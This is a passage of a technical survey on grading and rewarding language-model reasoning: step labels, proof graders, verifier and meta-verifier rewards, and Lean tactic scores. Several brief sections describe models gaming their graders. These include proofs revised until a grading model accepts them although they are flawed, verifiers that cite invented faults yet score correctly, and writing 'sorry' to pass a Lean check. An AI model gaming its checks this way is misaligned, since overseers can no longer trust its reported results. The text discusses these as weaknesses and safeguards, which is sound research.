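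*The Critical Horizon* proves a general version in which each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good early step and a bad one. The number of verdicts needed then grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps remaining. In one of its examples, a million verdicts are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places from the end when $\eta$ is 0.9, but only about 32 when it is 0.7. According to the paper, Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply in this setting because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

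Another way to use steps is to show the learner correct ones. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, studied a learner that has to identify a procedure from examples, either from inputs and answers alone or with the chain of thought (CoT), meaning the intermediate steps, as well. Let $h_\star$ be the true procedure, and consider every candidate $h$ that gets more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers wrong. The CoT information is

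$$I(\varepsilon) = \inf_h \left(-\ln \Pr[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ agree on both steps and answer}]\right).$$

The amount of data needed is proportional to $1/I(\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ when the learner sees only answers. Suppose a faulty procedure gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs but differs from the correct procedure in its answer or its working on half of them. To have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, a learner needs about 300 examples if it compares only answers, but five if it also compares the working.

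The size of the gain varies greatly with the task. For small finite automata reading strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that seeing the automaton's internal states would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 600, and the simulated gains were between 100 and 1,000. For a procedure that repeatedly produced a new symbol from a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted gain was a factor of 6 and the simulated gain was about 5.

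This setting is closer to imitating human-written solutions than to training on step labels, because the learner sees a correct procedure at work and doesn't receive marks on its own attempts. The steps don't always help. If some candidates produce all the right answers but none can reproduce the demonstrated steps, a learner that tries to match the steps may be unable to tell good candidates from bad ones.

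### Learning to locate errors from verdicts

A model can learn to label steps without seeing any step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model read a solution, reason about it in writing, label each step, and then predict whether the solution was correct. The reward depended only on that prediction. GRPO credits every token equally, so a correct prediction also reinforced the reasoning and step labels before it.

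On ProcessBench, a model has to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Training on about 3,200 solutions with verdicts raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A second model of the same size reached 77.7. Two earlier verdict-only methods, which produced step scores directly without written reasoning, scored below 30 when applied to the second model. These methods had the same number of verdicts, so the difference must come from how the model used the verdicts.

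Fan and colleagues explain the result with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning contains about the step labels. The bound is the model's uncertainty about the verdict before it reasons, minus one term for wrong predictions and another for any uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if the step labels were known. Under the product rule without completeness, the last term is zero because the step labels determine the verdict.

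But a yes-or-no verdict has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bound can't guarantee more than that. Locating the first error in the eight-step example takes 2.5 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the model became so good at locating errors. More likely, the model already knew enough mathematics to check individual steps, and rewarding correct verdicts taught it to do so more reliably. The step labels could be worked out from the solutions, so the verdicts didn't have to contain them.

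The gains were smaller on tasks where agents search for information or use tools. There the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. This fits the bound's last term, since an agent can take sensible steps and still fail, in which case the step labels don't determine the verdict.

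## Asking for a written proof instead of an answer

Researchers can measure how much an answer key misses by grading the same response twice, first by its final answer and then as a proof. Only the output function changes between the two gradings.

### The same solutions, graded twice

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Open Proof Corpus*, using 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark of recent competition problems with short final answers. They asked language models for full solutions and kept only those with the correct final answer, letting a model try again if necessary. Human judges then marked each remaining solution as a correct or incorrect proof.

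Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy once the judges also required a valid proof. Dekoninck and colleagues put the loss for OpenAI's o3 at almost 30%, but they also report that only 59.5% of its answers contained a correct proof. The two o3 figures are easier to reconcile if the 59.5% is a share of all the problems, including those o3 got wrong, in which case about two-thirds of its correct answers came with a valid proof. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so grading only the final answers would have shown little difference between them.

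The 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students, or reached the last stages of selection for it. Their guidelines specified which omissions a correct proof could contain. About a tenth of the 5,062 proofs in the full corpus went to a second judge, and the two judges agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

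$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%.

That rate is too low to explain o3's result, but it makes Gemini 2.5 Pro's harder to interpret. Even if all of Gemini's proofs had been valid, judges who wrongly rejected one in twenty would have recorded a loss of 5%. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. If judges mainly err by passing flawed proofs, the true loss is larger than 8%.

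Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have done well on harder material. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded proofs for 272 university-level problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4% of them and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8%. The study gave no separate score for final answers, so it doesn't show whether the gap between answers and proofs has closed. Any single figure for that gap would also depend on the mix of problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed on every differential equations problem, where a standard method often works, but on only 27.3% of combinatorics problems.

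The pass rate also depends on the grader. When Gonzalez and colleagues had the language model Llama 4 Maverick grade the proofs, it passed 90.2% of them, while the human experts passed 67.7%.

### Turning proofs into answers, and answers into proofs

Answers are much easier to check than proofs, so some researchers rewrite proof problems as questions with short answers. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) does this in its IneqMath benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions ask for the best possible constant in an inequality, and others ask which relation holds between two expressions.

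Suppose the original task is to prove that $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$ for all positive $a$ and $b$. The new question could ask for the largest $C$ such that $a^2 + b^2 \ge Cab$ always holds. Setting $a = b = 1$ shows that $C$ can't be more than 2. A model could stop there and correctly answer "2" without giving the original proof, which is that $(a-b)^2$ is never negative, so the inequality holds when $C = 2$. The same shortcut fails for $a^2 + 4b^2 \ge Cab$. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives 5, but the correct value is 4, because the ratio of $a^2 + 4b^2$ to $ab$ is smallest when $a = 2b$.

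IneqMath uses one language-model judge for the final answer and four more for the steps. Accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when the steps were also judged, and OpenAI's o1 scored below 10% overall. Larger models and longer reasoning brought only limited gains in overall proof correctness. Mistakes by the judges could account for some of the fall. If each of the four step judges wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one check, which is still far less than the largest drop.

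Dekoninck and colleagues converted problems in the opposite direction in another part of their corpus. They took 114 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, and added the answer to the statement of each problem that had one. A model then gets no credit for repeating the answer, so the grader assesses only the argument.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) gives graders one rubric for proofs and another for calculations. Its collection contains 1,051 Putnam problems, of which 803 ask for proofs and 248 for calculations. The wording of a problem decides which rubric applies, even when a good solution would be much the same either way. For example, a problem from 1938 asks for the best proportions for a buoy, and the answer is a height-to-radius ratio of $\tfrac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$. If the problem asked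 for a proof that this ratio is best, the solver would use the same calculus.

A grader can also check both the answer and the argument. Under the standard grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a solution is correct only if it is logically sound and reaches the right final answer. A sound and complete argument can't reach a wrong answer, so the answer check mainly protects against a grader who misses an error. Under a stricter prompt in the same study, the grader must quote and analyse the whole proof a few sentences at a time, then return one word, "correct" or "incorrect", for the whole solution.

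### One score for a whole proof

A verdict of this kind can also serve as a training reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used one because an answer key can reward faulty reasoning and because many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Their method has four main stages:

1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a language model write solutions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details earned 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap earned 0.
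2. They trained a verifier to read a proof, describe any faults and predict the experts' score. If the experts gave $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, provided that it followed the required format. Predicting 1 for a proof that deserved 0.5 therefore earned 0.5.
3. They trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward.
4. They required the generator to follow each proof with an analysis of its own work and a predicted score.

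The last stage addressed overconfidence. When the generator had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Other models have the same weakness. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model output a statement that it couldn't solve the problem.

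Let $s$ now be the verifier's score for the generator's proof, $s'$ the generator's own score, and $m$ a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the self-analysis. For a correctly formatted response, the generator's reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

With $m = 1$, the most favourable case, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
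| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof failed, but it can't gain by failing on purpose. Honestly reporting a worthless proof gets a lower reward than writing a proof with minor flaws, even if the generator overrates the flawed proof.

This method also trains with GRPO. It gives the proof a single verdict, but the text being judged is all reasoning, so it could be called either outcome supervision or process supervision. The same is true of QED-Nano's grading.

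How much the generator learns about a particular step depends on the score. The rubric gives a 1 only to proofs in which every step is correct and clearly shown, so a 1 labels every step as correct, as a pass does under the product rule. A 0.5 for a twenty-step proof means something is slightly wrong or missing, but the problem could be in any of the twenty steps. The verifier's written analysis may identify the faulty step, but only the score is used in the reward for the proof.

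After training, the generator uses the written analyses to revise its proofs. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and obtained 64 analyses of each. In each round, they selected the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses, favoring those that reported faults, and had the model write improved versions. They stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

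Repeated revision can also produce proofs that satisfy the grader without being correct. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes flawed proofs that the grading model rated largely or completely correct, probably because the solver had revised them in response to that grader's feedback. The paper compares this to reward hacking. Human experts assessed DeepSeekMath-V2's final competition proofs, so those results don't rest on the verifier's assessment alone.

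### The right score for the wrong reasons

The verifier's original reward had the same weakness as an answer key. The verifier wrote a list of faults followed by a score, but apart from a format check, its reward depended only on the score. Suppose step 3 of a proof contains a fatal error and the experts have given the proof 0. A verifier that wrongly objects to step 2 still earns full reward if it also gives the proof 0. Its score is right by luck, like the answer from the response that simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. If $f$ keeps only the score, this verifier produces the same artifact as one that finds the real error.

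Shao and colleagues added a check that they call meta-verification. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict the experts' ratings. Its rating then became another factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

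In the example, $R_{\text{score}}$ is still 1, but the invented fault should bring $R_{\text{meta}}$ down to 0, and the whole reward with it.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. A researcher who compared only the scores would have seen no improvement. The meta-verifier that produced the 0.96 figure also supplied the training reward, so some of the rise may come from analyses that exploit its mistakes.

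The starting figure of 0.85 is also fairly high, so rewarding scores alone hadn't filled the analyses with invented faults. This agrees with the result from Fan and colleagues, whose model became much better at locating errors when its reward depended only on verdicts.

Meta-verification moves the weakness up a level without removing it. The meta-verifier also writes an explanation before giving a score, and its own reward depends only on the score and the format. It could give an analysis a low score for an invented reason and still earn full reward if the analysis deserved that score for a different reason. The danger should shrink at each level if Shao and colleagues are right that checking a named fault is easier than searching a whole proof for faults.

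They used that difference to label new proofs automatically. For each proof, the verifier wrote several analyses. If an analysis reported a fault, several meta-verifications checked it, and the fault counted only if a majority confirmed it. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis had given it if enough of the analyses with that score were confirmed. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. A 1 means that repeated searches found no confirmed fault, which is weaker than a positive check of every step.

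### Where a proof begins and ends

Even a grader who intends to read the whole proof has to decide which text belongs to it. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* when they compared an automated grader with human experts. The experts scored 435 solutions to competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The automated grader, ProofGrader, ran o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and took the median score. On average it came within 0.93 points of the experts.

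Ma and colleagues then examined 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had missed the experts' score by two points or more. Some of these scoring errors came from abandoned attempts. A language model often starts a wrong argument, abandons it, and begins again. Human graders judged the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the errors in every attempt and sometimes gave a correct proof a score near zero. For example, on a problem from the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 wrote some incorrect equations and wrongly ruled out a range of solutions, then restarted and produced a valid proof.

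The experts and ProofGrader used different output functions. The experts' $f$ discarded the abandoned attempt, while ProofGrader's kept it. A strict reader could defend either verdict, because the full text contains invalid steps but the final argument doesn't. The experts' choice seems better for finding out whether the model has proved the theorem, though ProofGrader's might suit someone who wants to discourage false statements anywhere in a response.

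To cut out abandoned attempts, a grader sometimes has to understand part of the reasoning first. Suppose a model wrongly claims that $n$ must be even, gives up on that approach, and begins its new argument with "since $n$ is even". The false claim appears in the abandoned section, but the final proof relies on it. The grader therefore has to trace which lines the conclusion depends on before it can decide what to grade.

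A fixed format avoids much of this work. DeepSeekMath-V2's instructions require the generator to put its solution under a set heading, so any reasoning written before that heading is not graded.

Graders also differ on how much a proof may leave out. Under Shao and colleagues' rubric, a proof can't get full marks if it cites a result from a paper without proving it. Ma and colleagues told their models they could use any theorem famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two rubrics for each problem. One follows the standards of an undergraduate course and requires step-by-step derivations, while the other allows a proof to omit a step that a specialist would find trivial. A line that is valid under one rubric can be a gap under another, so graders can label the steps from the text only after someone has chosen a rubric.

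A marking scheme determines what counts as a step. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Ma and colleagues' scheme awards one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that a certain polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and two for a final lemma. The grader in effect labels four large steps and reports their total score, minus any deductions. A score of 5 out of 7 could mean that any one of the three two-point steps is missing.

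A score out of 7 is still more useful than a pass or fail. When o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and a grader had to pick one per problem, ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 points and those of a simple pass-or-fail grader averaged 2.48. Picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. The finer scale explains only part of the difference, because graders that scored out of 7 without a marking scheme also did significantly worse than ProofGrader. The choice of scheme mattered too. With a single run of o3, replacing the scheme the experts had used with a newly generated one raised the average error from 0.96 points to 1.16 or 1.20.

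### A verifier that has to label every step

AI systems now write proofs of long-standing open problems. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *LeanPRM* that checking each step of such proofs is becoming a bottleneck. They trained a verifier that must label every step and give an overall verdict consistent with those labels.

The labels came from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A language model wrote each proof in ordinary sentences, each paired with a line of Lean code. It received no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes remained in the text. Lean then checked the code in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later steps counted as incorrect. Because code can fail even when the mathematics is sound, the researchers used a second model to help separate mathematical errors from purely formal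 ones, and kept an incorrect proof only if its first failure appeared to be mathematical. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation.

The verifier never sees the Lean code. It reads the sentences, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict. Let $R_c$ be the fraction of correct steps that it labels correct, and $R_i$ the fraction of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the true verdict is $v$ and the verifier's is $\hat{v}$, its reward is

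$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\hat{v} = v],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\hat{v} = v]$ is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error, $R_{\text{step}} = R_c R_i$. For a proof without one, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 if it doesn't. The whole reward is 0 if the verdict contradicts the verifier's own labels.

One of the proofs has six steps, and the last two are incorrect. Five possible responses would earn these rewards:

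| Steps labelled incorrect | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Verdict | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | Incorrect | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | Incorrect | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | Incorrect | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | Incorrect | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Correct | 0.00 |

The first four responses all give the right verdict, so a reward based on the verdict alone would be the same for all of them. The step term distinguishes a verifier that finds the error from one that marks everything as wrong.

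Requiring the verdict to match the step labels causes a problem when a proof is unfinished. One 19-step argument in the test set was supposed to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics is zero, but it ends by defining $S$ as the sum of some coefficients, without producing the two numbers. Defining $S$ is a valid step, but if every step were labeled correct, the verdict would have to be "correct" too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore label the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect. The verdict then follows from the labels, but the last label no longer records whether that step is valid.

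To test the method, the researchers trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on different data for the same number of updates. One copy learned from LeanPRM's labels and another from the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues gathered. A third was trained to solve problems and rewarded for correct final answers. All scores in the table are out of 100, but they measure different things. LeanPRM-Bench measures how often the verifier labels every step of a proof correctly, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench test whether its overall verdict is correct, and the other two test whether it can locate the first error.

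| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on final answers | Trained on human step labels | Trained on LeanPRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Training on final answers raised the third copy's accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it made the model no better at checking proofs. The LeanPRM verifier did best on every benchmark except ProcessBench, one of the five. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas LeanPRM's labels mark the first unjustified step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested this directly.

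The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of step labels. The LeanPRM copy was trained on competition-style proofs, while the copy with human labels was trained mostly on shorter solutions that end in an answer. No copy was trained on the same proofs with verdicts alone. The labels are also noisy. When another model reviewed 30 steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 in each class to be sound. The practical gain was modest. When choosing one of 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem, the verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

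Step labels don't entirely solve the problem of invented faults, either. The verifier must write out its reasoning before the labels to earn the reward, but nothing checks that reasoning. A verifier can mark the faulty step as incorrect, give a reason unrelated to the actual error, and still earn full reward.

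## Proofs checked by a machine

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proofs that a model had also written in ordinary sentences. A model can instead write its whole proof in Lean. The graded proof is then code that a program can check in full, so no expert or second language model has to judge the steps.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a type of program called a proof assistant. Users write definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean's own programming language. Most users build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean.

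A theorem's statement becomes the first goal, which consists of a claim to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. The proof is usually a list of commands called tactics. Each tactic finishes the current goal or replaces it with one or more new ones. In a stage called elaboration, Lean runs the tactics, records the goals before and after each one, logs any errors, and builds a fully detailed proof in its underlying logic. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks the detailed proof against the statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that if this proof passes, nobody needs to read it to know that the statement holds.

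Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, give a short example. The problem moves the line $y = -3x + 5$ down three units and asks for a proof that the new line is $y = -3x + 2$. In Lean, an assumption called `h` defines $y$ as the function $-3x + 5$, and the goal is to show that $y(x) - 3 = -3x + 2$ for every $x$. Three tactics are enough:

| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
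| --- | --- | --- |
| `intro x` | Takes an arbitrary $x$ | $y(x) - 3 = -3x + 2$ |
| `rw [h]` | Replaces $y$ using the definition `h` | $(-3x + 5) - 3 = -3x + 2$ |
| `ring` | Does the algebra | None |

Without the second tactic, `ring` would fail, because it treats $y(x)$ as an unknown quantity and doesn't use `h`. Lean would then reject the proof and report where the error occurred. One run therefore provides both the verdict and the position of each error Lean finds.

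Running Lean on a proof written in Lean is a practical way to recover the step labels. The pass-or-fail verdict alone determines those labels only when the proof passes. The labels also depend on the setup, since a proof can fail because a Mathlib update renamed a lemma or because the checker ran out of time.

### A sound tactic and a finished proof

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) distinguishes a locally sound tactic from a complete proof. If Lean runs a tactic without logging an error, the tactic was a valid step for the goal it was applied to. But the proof is incomplete if other goals are still open when the code ends.

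Suppose the goal is to prove that a number is even and greater than 10. The tactic `constructor` splits this into two goals. If the next tactic proves that the number is even and the code stops there, both tactics are sound, but Lean rejects the proof because one goal remains. In the product rule, every $v_i$ is 1 but the completeness term $c$ is 0.

A system can treat unfinished proofs differently from errors. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model argue both for and against a claim, with a Lean proof for each side. It sorts Lean's response to a proof into success, error, or progress, meaning the proof is incomplete but the model can build on it. After a failed attempt, the model receives the error messages and remaining goals and can make up to three repairs.

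Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without proving it. Mathematicians use it to postpone part of a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how someone could use `sorry` to assume the Riemann hypothesis and rigorously derive results that depend on it. Lean issues a warning for `sorry` rather than an error, so a checker that looked only for errors would accept a proof consisting of that one word.

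The command `#print axioms` catches this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For the main results in *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper, the list contains only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A reward for Lean proofs needs a similar safeguard, or a model could learn to earn the reward by writing `sorry`.

### How much one tactic can do

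Tactics vary enormously in size, even though they seem like natural steps. According to Ji and colleagues, one powerful tactic such as `ring` can replace dozens of manual steps. In the line example, `ring` only removes a pair of brackets and subtracts 3 from 5, but even that becomes a longer chain of inferences in the detailed proof that the kernel checks.

Counting tactics isn't straightforward either. Lean records four entries for the three-line proof because it lists the `h` inside `rw [h]` separately. A developer could give one label to the whole proof, or one to each line, each of the four entries, or each inference in the detailed proof.

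The size of a step matters most when an automated tactic fails. Kim and Yun compare two models' proofs of a 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which includes showing that $x < 45/8$. One model called `nlinarith`, an automated search for proofs of inequalities, and the search failed. The other model proved some smaller facts first, and then `nlinarith` succeeded. The inequality follows from the problem's assumptions, so the error in the first proof shows only that Lean couldn't justify a true claim with the tactic provided.

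### A reward for every tactic

If the reward is 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 for any other, a proof that fails at the last step gets the same reward as one that was wrong from the start. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, give this as a reason to develop reward models that can judge a proof's quality. They tested whether existing models could tell a correct Lean proof from a flawed one. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct proof in both orders of presentation for 59.8% of pairs. Random guessing would score 25%, and the best model specialised in proving theorems scored 24.4%.

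Kim and Yun avoided the need for a reward model by using Lean's error log. They trained seven-billion-parameter models that write only Lean code, with no reasoning in words, on 10,000 problems. The models made four attempts at each problem, and an attempt counted as a failure if Lean needed more than 15 seconds to check it. Tactic $T_k$ in proof $Y$ receives the score

$$\varphi(Y, T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the proof passes,} \\ -0.05 & \text{if it fails and } T_k \text{ comes before the first error,} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it fails and } T_k \text{ is the first error or comes later.} \end{cases}$$

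The last case is called first-error propagation. Kim and Yun justify it by saying that a model writes one tactic after another, so everything after an error builds on an invalid beginning. A practical reason is that Lean often stops running a block of tactics at its first failure, so a later tactic may have no logged error only because Lean never ran it.

Suppose a proof has five tactics and fails at the third, and one of the other three attempts at the problem passes. The group's mean success rate is then 0.25, which Kim and Yun subtract from each score:

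| | Tactic 1 | Tactic 2 | Tactic 3 | Tactic 4 | Tactic 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Score minus 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The training method adds these numbers to the usual GRPO term, which in Kim and Yun's version is the proof's verdict minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here that term is $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$ for every token in the failed proof. Each tactic's number is added only to its first token, which is normally the tactic's name, such as `intro`. The total is therefore about −0.88 for the first token of a sound tactic and about −0.93 for the first token of the failing one. Training discourages both, and the failing tactic only slightly more.

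Every tactic in the attempt that passed scores 1, or 0.75 after the subtraction. Step labels add information only when the attempt fails, as in Lightman and colleagues' comparison.

The tactic scores make the most difference when all four attempts fail. The GRPO term is then zero, so a model trained on verdicts alone would learn nothing from the problem. The tactic scores remain at −0.05 and −0.1, which discourages everything the model tried, but the sound beginnings less. If all four attempts pass, every term is zero.

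### What the tactic scores were worth

Kim and Yun trained two models, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and tested them on MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate exercises). The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts passed, with standard deviations.

| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
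| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0.0 |
| Verdicts only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The largest improvement over a starting model was 2.5 points, for STP-Lean on MiniF2F. Nearly half of that came from verdicts alone, and adding the tactic scores contributed the other 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 test problems. On ProofNet, which has 186 test problems, adding tactic scores improved the DeepSeek model's result by less than two problems and did not improve STP-Lean's.

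The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. Kim and Yun also ran the tests with 32 attempts per problem, for a total of eight comparisons between combined training and training on verdicts alone. Combined training did better in seven, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and tied in the other. But the eight results aren't independent, because they come from only two pairs of trained models. If the standard deviations reflect repeated sampling from one trained model rather than repeated training, they understate the uncertainty.

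In another experiment, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score, −0.1, so the scores depended only on the verdict and not on where the error was. This version of STP-Lean reached 58.7 ± 0.8 on MiniF2F with 64 attempts. With 32 attempts it scored 57.7, compared with 57.1 for the standard version. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore have come from applying the verdict a second time, at the names of the tactics, rather than from locating the error. On ProofNet the version without locations did worse than the standard one, by 0.9 points with 64 attempts and 1.0 with 32, so the position of the error may have helped there.

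Where the extra reward goes seems to matter. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, Kim and Yun got 59.2% when they put it on a tactic's first token, 57.8% when they spread it over all the tactic's tokens, and 57.5% when they put it on the last token. They think the first token works best because the choice of tactic determines the strategy and the goals that follow.

Ji and colleagues had tried rewards based on Lean's record of a proof a year earlier, without clear success. Training on verdicts alone raised their model from 63.1% to 68.4% on MiniF2F. They then tested three additions to the reward:

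| Addition to the verdict | MiniF2F |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% |
| Number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Use of powerful automated tactics | 68.0% |
| Reduction in open goals | 67.2% |

These differences amount to between one and three problems. This result doesn't contradict Kim and Yun's, because Ji and colleagues added the extra rewards only to proofs that had passed. Every tactic in those proofs was already known to be sound, so the extra rewards measured style or efficiency and couldn't help the model locate an error.

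The reward for reducing open goals also gives no credit for some necessary steps. A tactic earns $\max(0, 1 - g_{\text{after}}/g_{\text{before}})$, where $g_{\text{before}}$ and $g_{\text{after}}$ are the numbers of open goals before and after it. In the proof about the line, `intro` and `rw` each leave one goal open and earn 0, while `ring` finishes the proof and earns 1. Splitting a goal into two easier ones also earns 0.

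Ji and colleagues had more success when they gave the error messages to the model as text. Their main method lets the model submit a proof, read Lean's response and revise. It scored 68.4% on MiniF2F, as shown in the table, compared with 65.5% for reinforcement learning without the messages. With a stronger starting model, the advantage was only one point. A model can therefore use the location of an error even when the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof.

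### Valid steps that the answer does not use

Checking validity doesn't show whether a step was worth taking. Kim and Yun found an example in their model's attempt at a 2019 Olympiad problem, which asks for every function $f$ on the integers that satisfies

$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b)) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for $a$ and $b$, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed because it can't handle an unknown function. The nine substitutions didn't lead to a proof, but they were valid and came before the error, so each scored −0.05.

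The same attempt shows a weakness in first-error propagation. The proof had two halves, one showing that any such function must have a certain form and the other showing that functions of that form satisfy the equation. The first error was in the first half, so every tactic in the second half scored −0.1, whether or not it was sound. If the model had written the second half first, the sound tactics in it would have scored −0.05. Still, the rule seems to help on balance, since removing it lowered STP-Lean's results on both benchmarks.

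*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes PROOF-R1, a method for logic problems whose premises are given in both ordinary language and formal logic. For each step, the model must state a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the logical rule used. An automated solver (not Lean) then checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements, meaning that they can't all be true while the conclusion is false. Later steps can rely only on premises and on conclusions that have passed this check.

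Suppose the question is whether Alex has access to a building. The premises are that Alex is an engineer, that engineers are employees, that employees have badges, and that engineers have access. A model writes:

1. Alex is an employee.
2. Alex has a badge, from step 1.
3. Alex has access, because Alex is an engineer.

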